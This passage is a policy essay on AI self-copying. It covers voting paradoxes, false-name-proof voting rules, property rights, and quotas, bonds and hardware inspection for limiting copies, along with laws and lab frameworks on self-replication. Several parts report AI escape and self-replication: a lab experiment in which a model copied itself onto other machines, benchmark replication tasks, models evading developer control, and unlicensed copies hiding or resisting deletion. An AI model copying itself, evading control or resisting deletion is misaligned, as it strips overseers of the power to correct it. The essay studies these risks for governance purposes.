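In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2015) calls this conflict the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a machine that announces it is self-aware, and nobody can disprove it. The machine claims the right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce, citing the Supreme Court case that called reproduction a basic civil right. Its copies then ask to count toward representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks which right to take away, "the fundamental right to copy, or the democratic right to participate".

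Calo doubted that machines would match human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He used the paradox to criticise scholars who picked one manageable question about conscious machines, such as whether people could shut one down, and ignored the rest. In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), he gave a more extreme case, in which an AI makes 10 million versions of itself every second. He also asked whether a robot with an adult's mind would have to wait 35 years to run for president.

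Counting the copies for representation would matter even if they never got the vote. The United States divides House of Representatives seats among the states by counting all residents, including children and non-citizens. If the count included AIs, a state whose data centres ran 10 million copies would gain about 12 of the 435 seats, and its human voters would elect the representatives. The original Constitution similarly gave enslavers more power by counting three fifths of enslaved people toward their states' seats.

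Legislators could also refuse or limit both the right to vote and the right to replicate. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Their argument covers more than copying, because a company that trained ten million different AIs to favour lower taxes would affect an election as much as one that copied a single AI ten million times. It also means that refusing AIs a right to replicate would not be enough to make their votes safe, because people could still copy them.

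### Voting rules that resist false identities

Computer scientists and economists have studied a similar problem on the internet, where one person can vote many times under different names. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the rules that meet this condition, treat every candidate alike and never make a voter better off by not voting. With two candidates, the best such rule elects a candidate if every voter prefers that candidate, and otherwise tosses a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that a candidate who leads by 100 votes to 1 has only an even chance of winning under this rule.

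The reason is easiest to see when a cheat can only submit the same ballot again. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers this case. A second identical ballot must never help a cheat who casts it, and it must never hurt a real second voter with the same preferences. The result with the second ballot can therefore be neither better nor worse by those preferences, which means the ballot must change nothing. A hundred ballots for A then count the same as one, and a vote of 100 to 1 is equivalent to a tie.

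Bonifacio and Fioravanti also discuss rules for choosing any number of projects from a list. If voters can judge each project separately, the rule can approve every project that at least one voter wants, or only those that every voter wants. Making copies gives an agent no advantage under either rule, but a majority has no advantage either.

The results are better if extra votes cost something, as copies do. Wagman and Conitzer express the cost of an extra vote, c, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Cheating does not pay as long as one more vote never raises a candidate's chance of winning by more than c. When both candidates have some support, the rule that follows the majority most closely gives the leader a winning chance of

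1/2 + c × lead,

up to a maximum of 1. If an extra vote costs $700 and winning is worth $1 billion, c is 0.0000007. In an electorate of 10 million that splits 51 to 49, the lead is 200,000 votes and the leader has a 64 per cent chance. With 100 million voters and the same split, the leader is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the rule almost always picks the majority's choice once the electorate is large enough.

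However, control of a national government might be worth far more than $1 billion to a copy family. If it were worth $1 trillion, a lead of two million votes would raise the leader's chance of winning from 50 to only 50.14 per cent. The cost of a copy would have to rise with the value of controlling the government to keep the rule safe from cheating.

Voters can also share the cost of cheating. Suppose that c is 0.15 and each candidate has two supporters. One more vote for A would raise A's chance by 0.15, so a supporter who paid for it alone would only break even. If the two supporters split the cost, both would gain. Wagman and Conitzer find that a rule that also resists groups that split the cost is much less accurate. In one example, where an extra vote costs a tenth of what winning is worth, the candidate preferred by two thirds of a very large electorate loses at least 40 per cent of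 the time. Copies that all benefit from the same result could easily form such a group.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti note that some blockchain organisations, whose participants make decisions online and may be anonymous, discourage duplicate identities by making it costly to take part. Governments usually avoid duplicates by checking each voter's identity. An identity check would not be enough for AIs, because each copy is a separate instance. The law would also have to decide which instances count as the same voter.

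### One vote for each copy family

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that duplicates share their creator's voting power, which would remove the reason to make copies for an election. If an agent made 59 copies, each of the 60 would have a sixtieth of a vote. They could vote separately, or hold a ballot among themselves and cast one whole vote.

As with payments to copy families, the weakness is that someone can alter a copy slightly and register it as the founder of a new family. The temptation is greater with votes, because control of a government can be worth far more than a fixed payment. If it cost $10,000 to make a variant different enough to count as new, the 78,000 votes in the 2016 example would cost $780 million, which is less than the two sides spent in the actual election.

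A stricter definition of a family would leave most agents with almost no vote, just as it would with payment. It could also fail to group agents by whether they will vote alike, which matters most in an election. Copies can come to disagree after years in different jobs, and models from rival developers can be quite similar.

If an agent's vote were divided among its copies, a thief could claim most of it by running unauthorised copies, as with a divided bank account. To prevent this, the electoral register would have to list only copies that the agent had agreed to.

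### Reserved seats and vetoes

A country could give AIs a fixed share of power instead of counting their votes with everyone else's. A parliament might reserve 10 of its 100 seats for AIs, however many there were. Copying could not change the balance between humans and AIs, but it could still decide which AIs won the ten seats unless each family of copies had a limited vote. The AI members could also have more than a tenth of the power. If the human members split 47 to 43, AI members voting together would decide the result.

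Some countries have given groups of people a fixed share of seats in parliament. New Zealand created four Māori seats in 1867 and kept the number at four until the 1990s, although the Māori population would have justified more. Lebanon divided its parliament six to five between Christians and Muslims, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim population later grew faster, and the ratio became one of the grievances behind the civil war that began in 1975. The 1989 peace agreement made the shares equal. If AI agents had a fixed share, copying could make it look unfair within a few years.

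A separate AI chamber with a veto over changes to property and contract law would fit the coexistence proposal better. It would let AIs block a confiscation without letting them pass laws. But a limit on copying also restricts what AIs may do with their property, so a broadly worded veto would let them block the rules that limit their numbers.

### Voters designed to protect people

Giving AIs full votes would be safer under Shulman and Bostrom's idea of creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. Besides the moral objection to choosing someone else's preferences for one's own benefit, the idea faces a political objection, because a government that can fill the electorate with defenders of human rights can also fill it with its own supporters. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of committed minds could enforce either minority rights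 or tyrannical rule. The plan therefore works only if trustworthy institutions already control who may create voters.

The majority committed to human rights would also have to last. Suppose that 1 per cent of digital minds lack that commitment and double in number every six months, while the rest double every eight months because they spend some of their income on people. The uncommitted minds would become the majority after just over 13 years.

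*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critique of Bostrom and Shulman's paper, describes a hypothetical political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters on social media. After the candidate loses the election, the AIs keep posting, and urge people to fund time-travel research so that they can support the candidate in that election. The critique argues that free speech is the wrong way to think about this conflict, because the AIs are doing what their makers designed them to want, and people no longer want it done. If such AIs had votes, their makers' mistake would be harder to correct.

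### Property without votes

Salib and Goldstein avoid these difficulties by concentrating on private-law rights, but they do not rule out votes. They ask whether political rights, in which they include free speech, assembly and campaign contributions, would make humans safer. If politics is mostly about dividing public money, these rights are largely zero-sum and would do little to prevent conflict. If politics also shapes the rules of property and contract, AIs' other rights might be insecure without political rights. A future government could, for example, tax AIs so heavily that owning property meant little.

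Salib and Goldstein reply that many owners already live with this risk. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants, although neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax either group so heavily that its rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that their framework makes "no strong prediction" about whether AIs should have political rights. They think that giving AIs rights to replicate, to improve themselves and to have broad privacy would probably make humans less safe.

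The gains from trade are more likely to protect AIs when they are large compared with what a government could seize. Suppose AIs own $10 trillion of property, and trade with them is worth $1 trillion a year to humans. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, trade that continues indefinitely is worth $20 trillion to them, so seizing the property and ending the trade would be a mistake. But a government that looks only four years ahead would value the trade at less than $4 trillion and might seize the property anyway. If the AIs' property grew to $40 trillion while the value of trade stayed the same, even patient voters would gain from seizing it. Copying makes this more likely, because AIs' wealth can grow much faster than the number of people they trade with.

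A government can also take a great deal without ending trade. In a simple model, the tax rate that raises the most money is

1 ÷ (1 + e),

where e is the percentage by which taxed activity falls when owners keep 1 per cent less of what they earn. If e is 4, because owners can easily move abroad, the best rate for the government is 20 per cent. If e is 0.25, it is 80 per cent. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an 80 per cent tax on AIs' gains from trade would cut them from 3 to 0.6 a round. AIs would then need more than 8,300 rounds of peace, instead of 1,667, to earn more than they could from a surprise attack.

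Foreign companies are relatively safe because they can leave and because their own governments may defend them. AIs have no home government, but an agent can move to another country by running a copy there. This protects the agent's skills and future earnings better than its land or data centres, which have to stay behind.

Some groups without the vote have kept their property rights, while others have had theirs restricted. In 1848, New York gave married women the right to keep their own property, nearly seventy years before the state let them vote, and the right survived. Their allies among the voters included fathers who did not want a son-in-law's creditors to take what they had left to their daughters. In 1913, California barred immigrants who could not become citizens, most of them Japanese, from buying farmland. Some families got around the law by buying land through companies or in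 the names of their American-born children. Voters tightened the law in 1920, and it lasted until 1952. Japanese farmers were productive and paid rent to many white landowners, but they competed with farmers who could vote.

In 1972, Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, expelled most of the country's Asian minority and seized their businesses. The economy suffered badly, as one would expect from Salib and Goldstein's argument, but that prospect had not stopped him. A vote might not have helped either, since many Ugandan citizens of Asian descent also lost their property. These cases suggest that owners without votes are safest when they have allies in power and independent courts to appeal to. A constitutional right to compensation for seized property would give AIs some protection without a vote, but would not stop heavy taxation.

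### A permanent underclass

Non-citizens are also an imperfect precedent because most of them can vote in another country, and many can become citizens where they live. An AI barred from voting would have neither option, nor would its copies. Bostrom and Shulman write that the most important purpose of rules against discrimination is to prevent digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". They allow exceptions for practical reasons, such as limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Denying every AI the vote goes much further, since it would also exclude an AI that nobody could copy.

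The lack of a vote could make other abuses harder to correct. If compliant copies need rights they cannot sign away, only legislators can create those rights, and they would answer to human voters, some of whom would profit from cheap, compliant labour.

The critique of Bostrom and Shulman's paper objects that ideas such as consent and caste come from creatures that evolved to resent servitude. An AI might not resent it, in which case the main ethical question would be which desires its makers should give it. Salib and Goldstein similarly suggest that denying an AI a right may not wrong it if the AI does not value that right for its own sake. But even an AI that cares only about prime numbers has a practical reason to want a vote if legislators can take away its computers.

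Some AIs will probably ask for rights. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists about AIs and other computer systems with subjective experience. Most expected a sizable number of these systems to claim consistently that they had such experience or deserved legal protection or civil rights. The median forecast had half of citizens supporting basic protection from harm ten years after the first such system, but only 30 per cent supporting broader civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who already thought the subject important.

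Political rights for AI are unpopular today. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Both groups strongly agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, but civil and political rights, including citizenship and voting, were among the rights they supported least. Legal rights in general have more support. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 38 per cent of American adults supported them for sentient AI in 2023.

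Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) surveyed 353 people who turn to AI for emotional support. It found that 8 per cent thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 38 per cent favoured limited rights, and 34 per cent wanted none. Even among these users, opinion therefore seems closer to the coexistence proposal than to equal citizenship, although few people have yet dealt with an AI that owns property or demands a vote.

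### Influence without votes

AIs could also affect elections without voting in them. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs with private-law rights could use their wealth to buy influence. They could pay lobbyists, fund campaigns or buy newspapers. American law bars foreigners from spending on elections, but American companies may spend as much as they like independently of candidates. An A-corp with an American owner would presumably count as an American company, even if an AI controlled its spending.

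Limits on donations have the same weakness as equal votes. If each donor may give a candidate $3,500, an agent whose thousand copies all count as donors can give $3.5 million. Bostrom and Shulman think that campaign-finance laws may need revision because they are based on the assumption that people find it hard to coordinate. They also suggest that freedom of speech might need limits for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign-finance laws may restrict billionaires and companies.

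Copies could also reach voters directly. A half-hour conversation with each of 160 million voters would take 80 million hours. A million copies, each talking to one voter at a time, could finish in less than three and a half days. A campaign with human volunteers could not do this at any realistic cost.

People who work for AIs, rent them land or own shares in AI-run companies would have their own reasons to vote for policies that AIs want. These allies would help protect AIs' property, as similar allies did for married women in New York. Keeping AIs out of politics completely would make their property less secure, but letting them spend freely on politics could give the richest copy families more power than any human voter.

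One compromise would be to limit the total political spending of all AIs and AI-run companies. Like reserved seats, the limit would not grow with the number of copies, though officials would have to divide the allowance among rival families of AIs. The limit would be hard to enforce, because an AI could pay people to campaign for it in their own names.

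## Limits on copying and how they could be enforced

A cap on political spending deals with only one effect of copying, so a government may prefer to limit the number of copies. It could not rely on agents being reluctant to copy themselves, because their owners may want more of them. Bostrom and Shulman argue that the law would have to regulate copying anyway, to protect the copies, because the companies and states that make them may lack the instincts that lead parents to look after their children.

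A limit could take several forms:

| Instrument | Who applies or pays | What officials check | Cost | Main problem it relieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Whoever starts the copy | Whether the deposit covers the copy's upkeep | A deposit | Claims on public support |
| Quota | Whoever wants to run a copy | Whether each copy has a licence | The market price of a licence, or nothing if licences are free | Sudden shifts in power |
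| Case-by-case permit | The copy's future owner or maker | Purpose, hardware, safety and treatment | A fee and a delay | Dangerous or badly treated copies |
| Tax per copy | Whoever runs the copy | How many copies are running | A fixed sum each year | Falling wages and tax revenue |
| Loss of private-law rights | Nobody applies; a regulator brings a case | Whether an agent copied itself without a licence | The agent's property and freedom to trade | Agents that ignore the other limits |

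### Bonds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could have children very quickly, they might first have to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. Suppose an AI copy costs $1,000 a year to keep running when it has no work. A $20,000 deposit earning 5 per cent a year would cover this indefinitely.

In the earlier example of self-financed copying, each copy earned $40,000 a year above its running cost, and the hardware for a new one cost $20,000. With the bond, a new copy costs $40,000, so the family doubles every year instead of every six months and reaches a million copies after twenty years instead of ten. If all of them then lost their work, the bonds would provide the $1 billion a year they needed, and the welfare fund would pay nothing. But the bond doesn't cap the number of copies, and a million of them would still be competing for jobs and could still act together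 in a conflict.

If an insurer guaranteed the $20,000 bond for $200 a year, the family of copies would grow almost as fast as before. Many bonds could also become too small at the same time, because a large population of copies might drive up the price of the energy they all need.

A maker that gets its $20,000 deposit back when a copy stops running has a financial reason to shut the copy down. The law could avoid this by giving the deposit to the copy once the copy has supported itself for several years.

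### Quotas and taxes

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest allocating reproduction permits by quota. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a similar scheme for humans in 1964, in which every woman would receive tradable certificates for about 2.2 children. A government could fix the total number of permits for AI copies and let holders trade them, or give each copy family a fixed number that it could not sell.

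If licences could be traded, they would go to the copies that earn the most, but one rich family could buy most of them. Fixed quotas would keep families closer in size, which matters if rival families are to restrain one another. But quotas would also give agents a reason to register slightly altered copies as new families.

A tax affects numbers less predictably than a quota. In the earlier model of wages, a tax of $3,500 a year on top of a running cost of $17,500 cut the workforce from 10 billion to about 5.5 billion. Suppose better hardware then halves the running cost:

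| | Workforce | Wage | Annual tax or licence price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement, with the tax | 5.5 billion | $21,000 | $3,500 |
| After it, with the same tax | 33 billion | $12,250 | $3,500 |
| After it, with a quota that keeps the workforce at 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | $21,000 | $12,250 |

The government could achieve the same result by raising the tax to $12,250, but it would have to notice the change and act in time. Under a quota, the price of a licence adjusts automatically, because competition pushes it up to the difference between the wage and the running cost.

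The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a quota depends on which mistake would be worse. If doubling in number once more might let a family of copies win a war, a quota is safer. If the harm grows gradually, as with falling wages, a tax may be better, because a quota set too low could prevent much useful work.

The quota in the table would make the licences worth about $66 trillion a year in total. If the government divided them equally among the 100 million human workers, each could rent out about 54 licences for roughly $660,000 a year. A quota could therefore replace lost wages, as long as people kept control of the licences.

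Limiting the number of copies gives owners a reason to run each one faster. One copy running at fifty times normal speed can do much of the work of fifty copies. A quota meant to limit the power of AIs might therefore have to measure computing power instead of counting copies.

### Permits and penalties

Officials who review applications one at a time can consider things that a bond or quota leaves out, such as what the copy will do and how the original has behaved. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a digital mind could have a bad life because of its design as well as its treatment. Requiring a bond would not reveal whether a copy had either problem.

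Reviewing every copy would be impractical, because it would take 50 million full-time officials to spend ten minutes on each of the 2.4 billion new copies a day in the earlier register example. Permits could instead cover batches. A hospital, for example, might get permission to run up to 500 temporary copies for reading scans. One safety test could cover many copies with the same weights, although it would not show what they might do together. AI reviewers would be faster, but they would have to be independent of the agents they reviewed.

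The law could enforce such limits by taking away some private-law rights from agents that copied themselves without a licence. Salib and Goldstein compare barring an AI from certain transactions to disbarring a crooked lawyer. They favour penalties that would seem severe for humans, arguing that very capable agents would find them less of a burden because they can comply more easily. They also warn that excessive penalties could make productive trade impossible.

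Severe penalties have another drawback. If an agent loses everything for making one unlicensed copy, nothing further deters it from making a thousand. It also has nothing to lose by attacking, which is the situation the coexistence proposal is meant to end. Penalties should therefore rise in steps, perhaps starting with a ban on renting more hardware.

The threat works only where AIs have rights to lose, which the state bans on AI personhood are meant to prevent.

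### Whether limits would be fair

Shulman and Bostrom test limits on AIs by asking whether the same limits would be fair to humans who had a machine that turned garden debris into babies. At one baby every five minutes, the machine would produce about 105,000 a year. The reason for a limit would be the speed of reproduction, not prejudice against AIs.

This argument supports modest limits better than a complete ban. Few people would think it fair to forbid the machine's owners from having any children, so a permanent quota of zero for AIs would fail the same test. The argument also assumes that the humans in the example would accept the limits. They could presumably vote on them, whereas AIs with property but no votes could not.

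The main objection to limits on copying is that people have a right to decide whether to reproduce. The leading American case is *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma wanted to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, and the Supreme Court struck it down for treating similar crimes unequally. Justice William O. Douglas warned that a government with the power to sterilise could cause groups it disliked to die out.

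A limit on copying is milder than sterilisation because it does not injure the agent, and an agent that has to wait ten years for a licence can still make an exact copy then. But Douglas's warning applies to AIs as well. Officials who disliked one copy family could keep refusing to renew its licences until its last hardware wore out. Applying the same rules to all families and allowing appeals to the courts would reduce this danger.

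The objection also assumes that copying is a form of reproduction. Creating a new instance does resemble having a child if the instance keeps its own memories and earnings and acts independently. But if it works for an hour, reports back and stops, creating it is more like hiring temporary staff, which is a form of growth. Governments already restrict the growth of companies, for example by blocking mergers or requiring larger banks to hold more capital.

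An owner might argue that copying an AI agent is speech, because its weights are a file of numbers. American courts have held that computer code can be protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program could do. By the same reasoning, publishing weights might get some protection, but running them would probably get little.

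Which copies a limit should count depends on its purpose. A million assistants that each last an hour have no plausible claim to a million votes or basic incomes. For that hour, though, they could be as dangerous as a million permanent agents. A limit that protects elections or public funds can ignore temporary instances, but one that protects human safety has to count every instance running at the same time.

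### Finding copies through their hardware

Registers of companies or individual agents would only include the copies that people declare. A government would have to look at hardware to find the rest. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could require data centres to identify their customers and chip makers to record their sales. Manufacturers could also design chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a digital licence.

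Counting chips gives only a rough upper limit on the number of copies. A server that can run 16 sessions of Kimi K3 looks much the same from outside when it runs only one. By Li and Bye's estimates, the same stock of chips could run at least eleven times as many copies of a cheap model as of the most capable ones. Developers can also switch chips from training to running agents, and OpenAI could have more than doubled its number of copies in 2025 by pausing all other uses of its chips. An accurate count therefore also requires information about the software.

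A simpler method is to stop building data centres. A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This would slow the growth in copies without anyone having to count them. But more efficient software would still let existing data centres run more copies, and the shortage of data centres would make their owners richer.

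Openly released weights weaken all these controls, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Running them still takes a whole server, so controls on chips can limit copies of the largest models. Chip controls are much less useful against smaller models that run on privately owned computers.

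Chip controls also do little to stop an agent that breaks into machines other people have bought. The blog Live in the Future describes a May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research in which an Anthropic model copied itself to other machines in 81 per cent of attempts. The researchers had told it to, and the target machines had suitable chips and a security flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find such machines.

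Countries may also compete by allowing more copies. Suppose two countries start with the same number of copies, and one lets that number grow by 10 per cent a year while the other lets it double every year. After ten years, the second country has nearly 400 times as many copies as the first, which can work for customers in the first country over the internet. The stricter country would lose business and military strength without protecting its workers' wages.

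Bostrom and Shulman prefer international rules because strict national ones would make the most ethically concerned countries uncompetitive. They also warn that a group of AIs with a shared goal could spread across several countries and survive action by any one country. An international limit would be easiest to enforce while a few countries controlled the supply of advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to countries that broke the limit. But countries cut off from these chips would have a stronger reason to develop their own.

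In the longer run, Bostrom and Shulman expect competition for resources in space. A society that used these resources to expand its population of robots and digital minds could soon dwarf societies that did not. An agreement covering only data centres on Earth would not prevent this.

### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society has to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that AIs may need something like child protective services, because an owner could secretly create, imprison and mistreat them. Enforcing a limit on copying would require similar access to private computers.

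One proposal for protecting privacy is an AI inspector that could examine everything on a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of the search. Anyone could check its published code. This would be less intrusive than a police officer reading the owner's files. But the owner would need proof that the program on the computer was the published one, and officials could still learn a great deal if they could choose the questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among a million. The law would have to fix the question in advance, for example whether an unlicensed agent is running.

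Even an accurate inspector would accuse many innocent people if it searched every computer. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million private computers run unlicensed copies, and the inspector wrongly reports one innocent owner in a thousand. It would accuse about 100,000 innocent owners along with the 1,000 guilty ones.

Inspecting only machines powerful enough to run many capable agents would spare most households. But as models became more efficient, the same power threshold would miss more copies, and officials would face pressure to lower it. The inspections would also be far more intrusive for AIs than for people, because searching the computer an AI runs on can expose its thoughts as well as its files.

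### What to do with unlicensed copies

Once officials find an unlicensed copy, they could delete it, store it or let it continue with fewer rights. Deletion takes few resources and prevents the maker from profiting. But if the copy has interests, deletion may punish it for what its maker did. It would also give unlicensed copies a strong reason to hide or fight, which is the problem the coexistence proposal is supposed to solve.

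An unlicensed copy may be less innocent than a child born in breach of a birth limit. If the original copied itself illegally and the copy has its full memory, the copy remembers deciding to break the law. On David Lewis's view of identity, that decision was the copy's own as much as the original's. A copy made by a thief, however, is plainly a victim. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

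Storing a copy is less final than deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers save the full state of their most advanced AIs whenever they end an instance, so that someone could revive it later. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this, or $10 for a copy that cost $10,000 to run. Copies with the same weights could share one stored file of those weights. If each copy's own context and memory took up a gigabyte, storing a million copies of Kimi K3 this way would take about 1,000 terabytes, compared with 1.4 million if the weights were stored separately for each copy.

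However, a stored copy has to trust people to revive it. If they never do, storage is no better for it than deletion. If the law released stored copies automatically after a few years, anyone who copied illegally would only have to wait. A better rule would require the maker of the copies to use one of its own licences for each copy that officials released.

Letting copies keep running, but with fewer rights, such as the reduced political power that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, can remove the motive for making them. For example, nobody would make a million copies to win an election if the copies could not vote.

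China's former one-child policy shows how such a penalty can harm the wrong party. Many parents did not or could not register children born outside the limits. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without the household registration they needed for schooling and healthcare, and the government did not order officials to register all of them until 2016. An unlicensed copy without the right to sue or keep its wages would be similarly easy to exploit, perhaps by the agent that made it. The law should therefore deny such copies votes and public payments but let them keep their private-law rights, and the maker should pay the fine.

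### Laws, bills and company rules on self-replication

Laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat self-replication as a dangerous ability to test for, not as an activity to license. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce such risks.

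California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Although the law does not name self-replication, this could cover a model that copied itself to outside servers, if the escape might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An escape that hurt nobody would be reportable mainly if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

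The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would set up a federal testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, including an analysis of any self-replication capabilities seen in the tests. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the plan would also have to propose continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could help enforce a quota. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a House bill that would fund research into ways to detect and prevent self-replication.

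Researchers already test whether AI agents can copy themselves. In one RepliBench task, the UK's AI Security Institute asked an agent to set up copies of itself across a network of machines, then checked whether each copy could do the same.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These traits include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also mentions subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability, but not self-replication.

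A ban on possession would in effect set a quota of zero for the systems it covered, however they were copied. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' description, the ban would cover AI already in use. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against self-improving AI, and he thought it might win some Republican support.

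After a meeting in Beijing in 2024, AI scientists from China and the West proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their rule would apply to copies that agents make on their own, but not to the millions that companies choose to run.

Developers' safety frameworks have given self-replication less prominence. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a warning level for models that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. DeepMind dropped that level in the February 2025 version. In April 2025, OpenAI placed autonomous replication in a category for further research, where it does not trigger specific safeguards. Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024 with a checkpoint that calls for more testing. Live in the Future reports that the company's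 2026 framework omits self-replication.

The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 addressed models that escape or become too capable, but did not limit how many copies a company could run on its own servers. The companies may reasonably consider hacking and automated research more direct dangers than copying, and they still have safeguards against those.
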